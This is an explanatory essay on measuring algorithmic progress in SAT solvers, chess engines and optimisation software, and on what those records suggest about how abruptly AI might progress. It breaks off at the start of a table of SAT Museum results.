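# Algorithmic progress in SAT solving, chess engines and other software as a reference class for AI

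## Why software records are used to think about AI progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in computing that comes from better methods rather than faster machines. Developers of chess engines and of programs that solve logical puzzles, plan production or split large numbers into prime factors have kept records of it for decades. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) took an interest in these records because AI is also software, and because nobody has a record of the event they most want to know about, in which machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

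### Two programs on one machine

An algorithm is a finite list of steps, exact enough for a machine to carry out, that turns an input into an answer. Two programs can reach the same answer by different steps, and one can be much faster. For example, a program might have to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million names. The simplest method starts at the top and compares each entry with the target, which takes a million comparisons if the name is last. A better method checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats with the remaining half. This never takes more than twenty comparisons, because halving a million twenty times leaves less than one.

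To match that in the worst case, the first program would need a computer fifty thousand times as fast. If computers doubled in speed every two years, that would take about thirty-one years. But the gain depends on the problem. On a list of ten names, the worst case is ten comparisons against four, and the method doesn't work on an unsorted list.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies advanced AI, defined algorithmic progress in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* as "better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware". It is also called software progress. Hardware progress means more computation per second or per dollar, regardless of the program being run. The two kinds of gain multiply, so a program that is a hundred times more efficient, on a machine that is a hundred times faster, runs ten thousand times faster. People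 therefore usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

### Reference classes, takeoff and jumps measured in years

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will go. Someone who predicts when they will finish this year's Christmas shopping from the date they finished last year is using one. Psychologists call this the outside view. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper for MIRI, Yudkowsky (2013) grants that it gives better predictions than imagining the errands in detail. He expects it to do worse when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. He argues that it is a warning sign when everyone finds a different class obvious. For the arrival of machines smarter than people, the futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, the economist Robin Hanson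 chose a handful of economic transitions such as farming and industry, and an online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, with a success rate of zero. Software records are another candidate, and they are attractive because people measured the progress, often while it was happening.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, people disagree about both how long takeoff would last and how abrupt it would be, and the emphasis has shifted from duration to abruptness. The essay quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's description of continuous progress, in which AI powerful enough to make the economy grow by, say, 50 percent arrives before AI powerful enough for 100 percent growth, probably years before.

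To make "abrupt" into a number, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts how many years early an advance arrived, compared with what the earlier trend would have led people to expect. AI Impacts is a research group that collects historical evidence bearing on the future of AI. Its researchers call a jump of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and a jump of at least 100 years a large one. The calculation is short:

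discontinuity = (progress since the last record ÷ past yearly rate) − years since the last record

As an invented example, suppose the best scheduling program could handle 100 jobs in an hour of computing in 2000 and 200 in 2010, an improvement of 10 jobs a year. In 2012, a new program handles 400. The gain of 200 jobs equals 20 years of progress at the old rate, but only two years have passed, so the discontinuity is 18 years, which is moderate. A large discontinuity, of 100 years, would have required a program that handled 1,220 jobs.

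But going from 100 to 200 in ten years is also a doubling in ten years. If the trend is exponential, going from 200 to 400 is one more doubling, or ten years of progress. It took two years, so the jump is eight years ahead of the trend, which is below the threshold. Two data points cannot show which curve is right. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* leaves the choice to researchers' judgment, leaning towards exponential curves in ambiguous cases. It calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend, so the jump in my invented scheduling program would not qualify.

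Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate adjusts for the pace of the field, which matters a good deal for software. A ten-year jump is a thousandfold improvement where performance doubles every year, but only a 22 percent improvement where it grows by 2 percent a year. A fast-moving field can therefore have no discontinuities on this measure and still see improvements that would be enormous in a slow field such as bridge building. The measure also ignores catching up, so if a trend stalls for a century and all the missing progress then arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the frequency it found is at most a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

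Jumps in AI progress matter because a jump could give one party a decisive strategic advantage over all others. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability in all areas) links a discontinuity to this outcome and to a single deployment on which everything depends. Rapid progress without a jump can have a similar effect. If AI improves AI, each step may be only slightly quicker than the last, so no single step is a discontinuity, but people living through this progress might still find it hard to distinguish from a jump.

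### Grace's six domains

Interest in software records began with that feedback loop. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky recast this as a question about returns, asking how much extra thinking ability a given amount of thinking produces and whether that is enough to keep the process going. He compared the process to a pile of uranium, in which the reaction dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average and grows if it causes more. He drew evidence from human evolution, chips and chess programs, among many other things. He observed that a modern chess program on a ten-year-old computer beats a ten-year-old program on a modern one. He left open whether early growth would be smooth or "jerky",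 which matters for policy because smooth growth would give people less reason to be nervous about a promising system that is still improving slowly.

Katja Grace, who helped with the research for that paper, studied the historical side of the question as a visiting fellow at MIRI. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) gathers data on SAT solvers (programs that decide whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true), chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (finding the best plan or schedule under constraints) and machine learning. The data came from competitions, rating lists, record tables, vendors' tests and slides from talks. Where hardware had changed along with the programs, Grace subtracted a rough estimate of its share from the overall progress. She described the result as "a collection of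 first glances".

She wanted to use these curves to infer what an intelligence explosion might look like. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in somewhere between six months and five years, that range is a first guess at how long an explosion would take. If much of the progress comes in big jumps from single insights, a small group could get far ahead of everyone else.

Her main finding was that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, and that most improvements were incremental, forming a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. The percentages are most naturally read as comparing orders of magnitude, so while machines became a thousand times faster, better programs contributed a further factor of roughly thirty to a thousand.

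Hanson, who saw a draft, thought it odd that hardware and algorithms improved at similar rates. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, he wrote that huge, tightly coordinated companies make chips, while many small artisans who copy one another make algorithms. The explanation that best fit what he had heard was that programmers always have more ideas than they can try, and faster machines let them try more. If so, hardware progress and algorithmic progress are less separate than the comparison suggests.

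The headline finding also draws on only some of the six domains. The evidence for smooth progress comes mainly from chess, Go and factoring, where Grace found fairly consistent gains over spans of a few years. In solver competitions, some logic problems took almost as long to solve two years later, while others took a tiny fraction of the time. In the limited data on optimisation software, some releases brought more than five times the gain of others. The comparison with hardware relies on the two games, with very noisy estimates for chess, and on simulations and optimisation problems that other people had singled out for their speedups. For instance, a report for the US Department of Energy attributed three orders of magnitude of speedup in simulating simplified magnetic systems between 1970 and 1995 to computers, and another seven to theory and algorithms. The report was written to make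 the case for large-scale simulation, and Grace warned that such examples were probably chosen to impress. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats her estimate of 50 to 100 percent "with low confidence", and that level of confidence seems about right.

Machine learning, the only one of the six domains that is itself AI, fitted the pattern worst. Grace found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, and she quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had the impression that software for vision and language tends to plateau well below human ability. By 2017 AI Impacts was noting that the field had sped up since her report. The report had included an early sign of this in an email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, about an October 2012 image-recognition contest in which Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of 15 percent and everyone else had 25. A forecaster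 who used AI's earlier plateaus as the reference class for its later progress would have greatly underestimated that progress.

Grace acknowledged that nearly all her data measure outputs, such as speeds, ratings and digits, and hardly any measure the work that went in. Even when a chess program belongs to one person, nobody knows how many hours that person spent on it or how much came from a wider community. She could assume that effort stayed about constant over a few years and look for other causes of a jump, but that assumption is much weaker over decades. Nobody can work out from outputs alone how much progress twice the effort would have produced.

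She also worried about selection bias, because people write about the algorithms that improved quickly. She therefore trusted competitions, which organisers plan before anyone knows the result, more than surveys made afterwards. SAT solvers did improve markedly faster in the surveys than in the competitions. Her own choice of domains is also slanted. In an online discussion of the report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one commenter guessed that she had picked the problems with the most accessible data, "so as to start under the streetlight".

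Qualities that are easy to measure may also improve fastest, particularly when developers use the measurements to guide their work. A speech recogniser's performance under fixed conditions, for example, is easier to measure than the range of conditions in which it works. Grace expected her figures to overstate progress in the qualities people care about. Whether progress is slowing also depends on the unit. A translation program arguably gains more usefulness when its accuracy rises from 90 to 91 percent than when it rises from 30 to 31 percent, so its usefulness may be growing faster even as its accuracy gains slow.

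### The argument, premise by premise

Put as plainly as possible, the argument from software records runs:

1. AI is software.
2. In the domains with good measurements, software improved mostly in small steps, at a pace comparable to that of hardware.
3. So AI will probably improve mostly in small steps too, at a pace the records help to estimate.

Timings of old and new programs on the same machine, chess ratings and factoring records all bear on the claim about measured domains. The claim must also account for awkward cases, such as codes broken by a sudden attack and celebrated algorithms that took years to make any practical difference. How quickly rivals caught up with a better program is also relevant, because a steady overall trend could hide one group's long lead.

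AI is software, but its progress may owe more to data and computing power than a chess engine's did, because modern AI systems get their abilities from training, which uses large amounts of both. For example, LeCun attributed the victory in the 2012 contest to a well-established method, a very efficient implementation on graphics chips and a large dataset. It is unclear how much of that counts as algorithmic progress. Evidence on how AI training works, and on how much of AI's improvement remains when the hardware is held fixed, is relevant to how far AI can be compared with other software.

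Besides the two premises, the conclusion requires that whatever made the old curves smooth also applies to AI. AI Impacts reasons in a similar way about technology in general. It considers the base rate of large jumps extremely low, then asks whether some feature of AI should make one more likely. One candidate is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, which somebody could find in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and large jumps have remained rare. It finds the arguments for an exception unconvincing so far but treats the question as open.

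A harder problem for the inference is that human researchers made all the progress in these records. Grace said that machine researchers might be more productive than human ones and attract far more investment, so past rates may not carry over. Yudkowsky argued that if engineers working at a constant speed double computing power every eighteen months, there is no reason to expect the same pace from engineers who themselves run on the faster chips. But if Hanson's guess about hardware is right, programs that improve themselves would soon be slowed by a shortage of computing power to test their ideas. This dispute depends partly on how much extra research effort improves software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines that question and concludes that feedback from automated research could more than offset diminishing returns. The data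 remain poor, however. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence about how research inputs turn into better software, the same gap Grace had found in 2013.

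## Separating software gains from hardware gains

Before anyone can work out what research effort does for software, they need to know how much the software improved. Historical records rarely give this directly, because people usually ran each new program on a newer machine. The obvious remedy is to run both the old program and the new one on both the old machine and the new one, which gives four running times. Let T(s, h) be the time that software s needs on hardware h for one fixed problem. The gain from software then has two values:

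software gain on the old machine = T(old, old) ÷ T(new, old)

software gain on the new machine = T(old, new) ÷ T(new, new)

These can differ a lot. The times below are invented. The new program can use many processor cores and a lot of memory. The old machine has one core and little memory, and the old program couldn't use more of either.

| | Old machine | New machine | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
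| Old program | 10,000 s | 1,000 s | 10× |
| New program | 2,000 s | 10 s | 200× |
| Gain from software | 5× | 100× | |

Together, the new program and the new machine cut the time from 10,000 seconds to 10, a thousandfold improvement. If the program is replaced first, software gets credit for a factor of 5 and hardware for a factor of 200. If the machine is replaced first, hardware gets credit for a factor of 10 and software for a factor of 100. Measured in orders of magnitude, software's share is 23 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second, and both calculations are correct. Much of the improvement comes from running the new program on the new machine, so software has no single share.

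Software and hardware gains can be multiplied only if both factors come from the same route. Multiplying the two larger figures in the table, 100 and 200, gives 20,000, which is twenty times the true improvement. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on optimisation software, multiplies a "machine-independent" software speedup of 780,000 by a hardware speedup of about 570,000 to get 450 billion. This is correct only if the software gain is the same on every machine.

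Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, separately measured the hardware and software gains for solvers, which are programs that find the best plan or schedule under constraints. To measure the hardware gain, they ran old code on a Pentium III and on a modern desktop. To measure the software gain, they ran old and new solvers on the modern desktop. The hardware gain averaged about 20-fold, but in one test it ranged from 16-fold to 47-fold depending on the problem. A program on one core of the modern desktop also ran half as fast when the other seven cores were busy.

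The remaining cell of the table is empty because current solvers don't run on the old 32-bit computers. Old programs do run on new machines, with some trouble, but they barely benefit from extra cores or memory unless somebody rewrites them. A comparison on the new machine therefore overstates the new program's advantage.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, filled all four cells for SAT solvers, using computers from 1999 and 2019 and counting the problems each solver finished within 15 minutes. Their main comparison, called a time-leap comparison, was between new solvers on the old computer and old solvers on the new computer, which performed about equally well. In the invented table, the new software takes 2,000 seconds on the old computer and the old software takes 1,000 on the new one, so the speedup from hardware is twice the speedup from software.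 This ratio is the same whether the speedups are measured forward from the old pair (10-fold for hardware and 5-fold for software) or back from the new pair (200-fold and 100-fold). A time-leap comparison can therefore show which of the two contributed more, but not how much either contributed.

Fichte and his co-authors warn that nobody can completely separate software gains from hardware gains, since programmers exploit new chips and chip designers adapt their chips to suit modern programs. Their comparison also leaves out most of the software gains from two decades of better compilers, because they ran the old solvers under modern operating systems and, where they had the source code, compiled them with modern compilers.

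### Christiano's two chess matches

Programmers write for the computers they have, which is one reason the software gain differs between machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a 2021 post on LessWrong, Paul Christiano attributed progress in chess engines to better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed to measure an engine by the computing power it needs to reach a given level of play, and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran two matches:

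- On the old engine's hardware, how little computing power does the new engine need to beat the old one?
- On the new engine's hardware, how much computing power does the old engine need to beat the new one?

To illustrate, he supposed that the new engine could win with 1 percent of the old hardware, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware to win. The new engine would then be 100 times better at the job the old engine's developers had in mind. The factor of 10,000 combines that improvement with adaptation, so adaptation alone accounts for the other factor of 100. The usual comparison, with both engines on one machine, would give a figure between 100 and 10,000, depending on the machine.

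Christiano wanted to know what a huge increase in software research would achieve. Gains from adapting software to bigger computers depend on getting bigger computers, so researchers who had to keep the same machines could not go on producing such gains. A forecaster who attributed the whole 10,000 to research would expect too much from additional researchers.

But the match on old hardware can understate progress, because hardly anyone still writes engines for the computers of the 1990s. Christiano would have accepted whichever modern engine works best on tiny machines, even if it wasn't the current champion. The choice matters, because of the three modern SAT solvers that Fichte and colleagues tested, the one that solved the most problems on the new computer solved the fewest on the old one. Linear programming has a more extreme case. In 2020, Koch and his co-authors knew of no leading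 solver that used graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes a family of methods that researchers are now developing for those chips, so timing these methods on a Pentium III would make little sense.

Christiano also wanted to match the old machine's memory and to leave out opening books, tables of solved endgames and learned rules of thumb if producing them took more computing than the old developers could have afforded. Otherwise some of the hardware gain would be counted as a software gain. One commenter thought this problem undermined the whole experiment, because the strongest engines use neural networks trained on games against themselves, and nobody could have trained such networks on twenty-year-old machines. Since the search methods were already old, the commenter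 credited most of the improvement to the hardware that made the networks practical. A table that records only the machine used for the match omits the computing used for training.

### The size of the problem

The software gain also depends on how large a problem the tester picks. Suppose a program must find the unbroken run with the largest sum in a list of n numbers, some of them negative. The crudest method adds up the numbers between every possible start and end point separately, so the work grows roughly as n cubed. A better method gets each sum by adding one more number to the previous sum, so the work grows as n squared.

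In a Princeton lecture, the computer scientist David R. Hanson (1996) gave running times for a crude method and a better one for the maximum subarray problem. For a thousand numbers, the crude method takes 17 minutes and the better one takes a second. For a million numbers, the crude method takes 300 centuries and the better one takes 11 days. On the same computer, the better program is thus a thousand times faster for a thousand numbers and about a million times faster for a million. Algorithm Wiki's *1D Maximum Subarray (Maximum Subarray Problem)* lists three later improvements, including a 1982 method whose running time grows only in proportion to the amount of input.

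Faster machines also lead people to care about larger problems. On a computer a thousand times as fast, the crude method can handle 10,000 numbers in the 17 minutes it used to need for 1,000. At the larger size, the better method's speed advantage rises from 1,000 times to 10,000 times. If testers use larger problems as hardware improves, the measured gain from software grows even if the software hasn't changed.

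A method whose work grows more slowly may not help on small problems. If each step of the n-squared method took fifty times as long, it would be slower than the n-cubed method on any list of fewer than fifty numbers. This is why Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, specify moderate-sized problems when they report that 30 to 43 percent of algorithm families gained at least about as much as hardware did. Thompson told MIT News, in *How quickly do algorithms improve*, that algorithms matter substantially more than hardware for problems with billions or trillions of data points.

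### Problems the old program never finishes

A ratio of running times can be computed only when both programs finish. Koch and his co-authors used a standard set of 240 planning problems. On 149 of them, no old solver finished within 24 hours, even on the modern desktop, while new solvers typically needed a couple of minutes. On the problems that both old and new solvers could solve, the software gain averaged about 50-fold, but this average leaves out the problems on which progress was greatest.

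The alternative is to pretend that the old program finished at the time limit. The true time might be anything above that, so the speedup depends on how long the tester was prepared to wait. Some testers also add a penalty by counting an unfinished problem as ten or a hundred times the limit. Koch and colleagues worked out what these conventions would do to their own results:

| Time limit | Unfinished counted at the limit | At 10 times the limit | At 100 times the limit |
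|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37× | 226× | 1,374× |
| 24 hours | 335× | 1,647× | 8,125× |

All six figures describe the same solvers on the same problems. The authors think it much sounder to report the gain of 50 on problems that both the old and new solvers can solve, and to report separately how many problems only the new solvers can solve. That seems to me the minimum, because even the gain of 50 depends on which easy problems a tester excludes as too quick to time.

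 The higher the threshold for "too easy", the larger the speedup.

Without a penalty for unfinished problems, a short time limit favours the older program. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point about a 21-year series of solver timings, in which the weaker early solvers presumably hit the limit more often and so looked better than they were. The unfinished problems are also likely to be the ones whose running times fall most. In the SAT competitions from 2007 to 2011, Grace found that times fell by 9 percent a year on industrial and handcrafted problems that had initially taken less than a second, and by 24 percent a year on those that had taken more than 100 seconds. Part of that difference is probably due to luck, because running times are noisy and a problem that took unusually long in one contest will tend to take less time in the next.

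*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites combined software and hardware speedups of between a thousandfold and a millionfold since the early 2000s for planning problems of this kind. Different conventions for handling unfinished problems could explain much of that range.

### Examples picked afterwards

Grace reproduces a set of logic problems that the computer scientist João Marques-Silva selected to illustrate the rapid progress of SAT solvers. One problem was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 1994 but took a hundredth of a second in 1996, at least 300,000 times faster. In the later competitions, times on industrial and handcrafted problems fell by an average of 19 percent a year. Part of this contrast probably reflects selection, because Marques-Silva chose his problems knowing how much solvers had improved on them. Some of it may be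 genuine, because the periods differ and it is unclear what hardware he used.

A standard test set helps, but it has its own biases. Koch and his co-authors point out that problems tend to enter a collection because they were hard for the solvers of the time, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Developers then tune their solvers to the published problems, so new solvers do better on them than they would elsewhere. A bias in the other direction arises because people avoid formulating problems that current solvers can't handle, so those problems never reach the collection.

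A few examples can mislead even when they are chosen without bias. Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings* compares four of its 113 algorithm families and finds that their rates of improvement differ by orders of magnitude, with some improving much faster than hardware and others more slowly.

### Seconds, ratios and ratings

The same progress can appear to slow down or accelerate depending on the unit. Suppose the best program for some task takes 1,000 seconds in 2000, 100 in 2005, 10 in 2010 and 1 in 2015. Measured in seconds saved, progress has almost stopped, falling from 900 to 90 to 9. Measured in percent, it is steady, because the time falls by 90 percent every five years, which forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Measured in tasks per hour, it accelerates, from 3.6 to 36 to 360 to 3,600.

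Chess adds a further complication because progress is usually measured in Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Doubling an engine's speed lets it examine twice as many positions, but each doubling adds fewer Elo points than the last. The LessWrong user hippke, who took up Christiano's challenge, estimated the gain at about 300 points per doubling for very small amounts of computing and about 30 points after ten or so doublings. The same proportional speedup from hardware therefore looks smaller in Elo when it comes later. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke attributed about half of the rating gain over ten years to hardware, but less than a quarter over twenty-five, and concluded that "a fixed percentage is not a good answer".

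The rating also depends on the opponents. Versions 3 and 13 of the engine Stockfish are 631 points apart when its developers test versions against one another, but only 379 points apart on a rating list that includes many different engines. Someone who subtracted a fixed allowance for hardware from the larger number would credit software with points that came from the choice of opponents.

Grace suggests that the relevant unit of progress for predicting whether self-improvement would accelerate is probably the one used for the inputs. If the input is computing time, for instance, the measure is how much computing time a better program saves, even where a rating or a percentage is easier to find.

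## Satisfiability solvers

Since 2002, developers of SAT solvers have entered them in regular competitions, where every program gets the same problems on the same hardware. The task is easy to state. Suppose a host is drawing up a guest list under three conditions:

1. Ann or Bob comes.
2. Ann comes or Bob doesn't.
3. Ann doesn't come or Cleo does.

Each guest is a variable, true if the guest comes and false otherwise. Each condition is a clause, a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. A SAT solver either finds values that satisfy every clause or proves that none exist. Chip designers, for example, use solvers to check whether a circuit can give a wrong output.

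Three guests allow eight possible guest lists, and each extra guest doubles that number. In the worst case, every known method takes exponentially longer as variables are added. Practical problems have turned out to be much easier than the worst case. *Assessing Progress in SAT Solvers Through the Lens of Incremental SAT* (Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) reports that solvers could handle at most a few hundred variables until the early 1990s. They now routinely handle a few million in many applications.

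### Backtracking and learned clauses

The main method of the early 1990s was DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it around 1960. It guesses a variable's value, works out what the clauses then force, and undoes the guess if they contradict each other. In the guest list example, it might first guess that Ann stays away. Condition 1 then forces Bob to come and condition 2 forces him not to, so Ann must come. The first two conditions then hold, the third forces Cleo to come, and Bob can either come or stay away.

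DPLL keeps no record of why a guess failed, which is costly on larger problems. Suppose a longer guest list includes these conditions:

- If Ann and Dan both come, Eve comes.
- If Dan comes, Finn comes.
- Eve and Finn don't both come.

These are clauses too, since "if Dan comes, Finn comes" means that Dan doesn't come or Finn does. The solver guesses that Ann comes, makes guesses about twenty guests who have nothing to do with these conditions, and then guesses that Dan comes. Eve and Finn must then both come, which the last condition forbids. DPLL withdraws the guess about Dan. But if it later has to change a guess about one of the twenty, it may try Dan again and run into the same contradiction. In the worst case this happens once for each combination of guesses about the twenty, or more than a million times.

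Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) traces the contradiction back to its cause. Finn is coming because of Dan, and Eve is coming because of Ann and Dan, so the contradiction arises whenever Ann and Dan both come. The solver adds a new clause, "Ann doesn't come or Dan doesn't", and goes back to the guess about Ann, skipping the twenty guests in between. Since Ann is coming, the new clause immediately rules Dan out. The clause follows from the original conditions, so it holds whatever the other guests do, and as long as the solver keeps it, the same contradiction can't recur.

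Fichte and colleagues also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written both DPLL and CDCL solvers in a uniform style and without special hardware tricks. On a 2019 computer, his DPLL program solved 4 of 200 problems and his CDCL program solved 98. On a 1999 computer, they solved 6 and 31, so plain DPLL gained nothing from twenty years of hardware improvements. The gap between the methods was smaller when another program simplified the problems first, with DPLL solving 45 on the 2019 computer and CDCL solving 104.

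### What later solvers added

CDCL first appeared in GRASP, a solver that João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah published in 1996. Solvers of that time chose their guesses by trying to satisfy as many clauses as possible, which took a lot of computing at every step (Biere, Fleury et al., 2023, *The SAT Museum*).

Chaff, from 2001, greatly reduced the computation needed to choose guesses and work out their consequences. A clause forces a value only when all but one of its alternatives have failed, so Chaff watches just two alternatives in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them fails, a technique called watched literals. To choose its next guess, Chaff keeps an activity score for each variable. The score rises when the variable appears in a newly learned clause and decays over time, so the guesses concentrate on variables involved in recent conflicts.

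MiniSat, released in 2003, shortened learned clauses by removing unnecessary alternatives and reduced the computation needed to maintain activity scores. It also left out features its developers considered redundant, and other developers built on its clean code. The main alternative starting point was Glucose, which was better at choosing which learned clauses to keep. According to Kochemazov and colleagues, the competition winners from 2005 to 2015 usually included a version of MiniSat or Glucose.

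Another group of improvements simplifies the problem. In the first guest list, conditions 1 and 2 can each be met by Ann coming, and condition 3 by her staying away. Combining each of the first two with the third gives "Bob or Cleo comes" and "Bob doesn't come or Cleo does". These two clauses replace the original three, and the problem no longer involves Ann. SatELite, a program that simplified problems this way before the search began, helped MiniSat win the 2005 competition by a big margin. PrecoSAT, which won in 2009, was the first to keep simplifying during the search. Doing so can help a lot, but developers found it hard to decide when to simplify and for how long.

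The 2016 winner alternated between two styles of search, one suited to problems that have a solution and one to problems that don't. CaDiCaL in 2019 and Kissat in 2020 added local search, which assigns every variable a value and gradually changes those values to satisfy more clauses.

### Progress in the competitions of 2007 to 2011

Grace measured how much faster solvers became between the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. Of 1,294 industrial and handcrafted problems, she used the 189 that recurred in consecutive competitions and that at least one solver finished. On average, the best time on a problem was 65 percent of the best time two years earlier, a fall of 19 percent a year. Times fell by 13 percent a year from 2007 to 2009, a rate that would halve them every five years, and by 36 percent a year from 2009 to 2011, which would halve them about every year and a half.

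The acceleration is less certain than it appears from those figures. The second interval contains only 51 of the 189 problems, and 37 of those had initially taken more than 100 seconds, the kind on which solvers improved most. In 2011 the organisers also switched to computers with a slightly lower clock speed but four times the cache and sixteen times the memory. However, Grace thought the difference between the intervals was probably too large for the hardware to explain, and solvers improved faster in the second interval on easy, medium and hard problems alike.

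Reductions in running time on individual problems were spread almost evenly from zero to nearly 100%, and a few problems took two to ten times longer than before. The average was therefore a poor predictor of the improvement on any particular problem.

Competition organisers publish their problems, so developers could have tuned their solvers to problems that were later reused. To check for this, Grace looked at randomly generated problems, which are new each time. Solving times for these problems fell by 12 percent a year at the 25th percentile and 29 percent at the 75th. She took this as a sign that tuning mattered little, but the evidence is inconclusive because one figure is below the 19 percent for reused problems and the other is above it.

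Her summary gives a different figure for the same competitions, an improvement in performance of 5 to 15 percent a year, depending on the type of problem. Only one of her overall averages, 12 percent, falls in that range. The mismatch is larger when the results are stated as speeds, because a 19 percent fall in running time is a 23 percent rise in speed. The detailed figures are better to use because she explains how she calculated them.

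Marques-Silva's comparison of solver generations looks far more dramatic. These are the times in seconds for five of the nine problems he used, as Grace reproduces them:

| Problem | POSIT (1994) | GRASP (1996) | Chaff (2003) | MiniSat (2003) | PicoSAT (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf1355-638 | 311 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| design_1 | over 1,800 | 34.55 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| fifo8_300 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 348.5 | 53.66 | 39.31 |
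| w08_15 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 99.1 | 71.89 |
| c6288 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |

Several problems go from hopeless to manageable in one generation of solvers, but not all in the same generation. Once a problem has become easy, later solvers make little difference, and PicoSAT is slower than MiniSat, which is five years older, on two of the four problems that both solved. Progress can therefore be smooth on average but abrupt for someone who needs one particular problem solved.

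The sizes of the jumps are less reliable, because three of the nine problems also appear in the earlier set that Marques-Silva picked to illustrate rapid progress. The timings are also rough. For 1994, the two sets list times of 1,805 and 311 seconds for the same problem, perhaps because he used different solvers. It is also unclear whether he ran the old solvers on old machines.

### The time-leap study

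Fichte, Hecher and Szeider's time-leap study covers two decades and includes hardware as well as solvers. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999 and 1.5 GB of memory. The new one, bought in 2019, had two Xeon processors running at up to 3 GHz and 128 GB of memory. The solvers had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each problem, so the new computer could use only a small fraction of its memory, but doubling the memory limit for some solvers made very little difference.

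The 200 problems came from a collection that other researchers had assembled from competitions around 2009 and 2012. Fichte and colleagues chose it because old solvers could finish some of the problems and new solvers still found them challenging. They rejected more recent competition problems partly because many were too big for the old computer. The number each solver finished was:

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
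|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the old solvers finished 53 problems on the old computer and 80 on the new one, while the new solvers finished 94 and 191. The new computer therefore added 27 problems for the old solvers and 97 for the new ones. The new solvers added 41 problems on the old computer and 111 on the new one. Software added 14 more problems than hardware, whether the two are compared as the first change or the second, but much of the progress came from combining them.

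That small lead depends on averaging. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers in a group finishes it, the new solvers on the old computer and the old solvers on the new computer tie at 124. The benefit of new hardware ranged from 3 extra problems solved for GRASP to 118 for MapleSAT. The study's conclusion that software mattered at least as much as hardware is reasonable for these solvers and problems, but six solvers are too few to establish a general ratio.

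Biere and colleagues, who call the experiment "bogus", have a more serious objection. Fichte and his co-authors hadn't checked the solvers' answers, and some were wrong. On one problem that has no solution, zChaff reported one within a tenth of a second, without making a guess. GRASP made the same mistake. The critics found seven more discrepancies in the results for new solvers on old hardware and nine in those for old solvers on new hardware. They argue that correcting the errors makes the new software look much better than it did in the published result. They add that Fichte's team promised to deal with the problem in an extended version.

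GRASP's scores in the study look too high. It beat zChaff on both computers, but in a later test by Biere and colleagues, which used repaired code and problems from the 2011 competition, GRASP solved 35 of 300 problems and the 2001 version of Chaff solved 103. The two tests used different problems and time limits, so wrong answers may not fully explain the discrepancy. But if wrong answers inflated the old solvers' scores, the study underestimates software's contribution.

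### Whether there has been a breakthrough since the early 2000s

That later test arose from a dispute about progress over the last two decades. Biere and his co-authors quote a claim that SAT solving has had "no major performance breakthrough" in nearly twenty years. They attribute it to Marques-Silva, in a 2019 talk, and to Sakallah, at a 2023 seminar. Marques-Silva and Sakallah had published GRASP, an earlier breakthrough.

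To answer them, Biere's group set up the SAT Museum, a collection of old solvers that still run. Some of the code had vanished from the web, and former competitors searched their old computers for it. The group's patches run to nearly 10,000 lines, because old programs silently cut off long clauses or failed on 64-bit machines. They ran 24 solvers, mostly competition winners, on 2016 hardware with 5,000 seconds per problem. In a 2024 talk, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, added the 2023 winner, the 2023 competition problems and a set of 5,355 problems from the competition's 2022 anniversary track. Some of the results are:

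| Solver | 2022 problems (of 400) | 2023 problems (of 400) | Anniversary set (of 5,355) |
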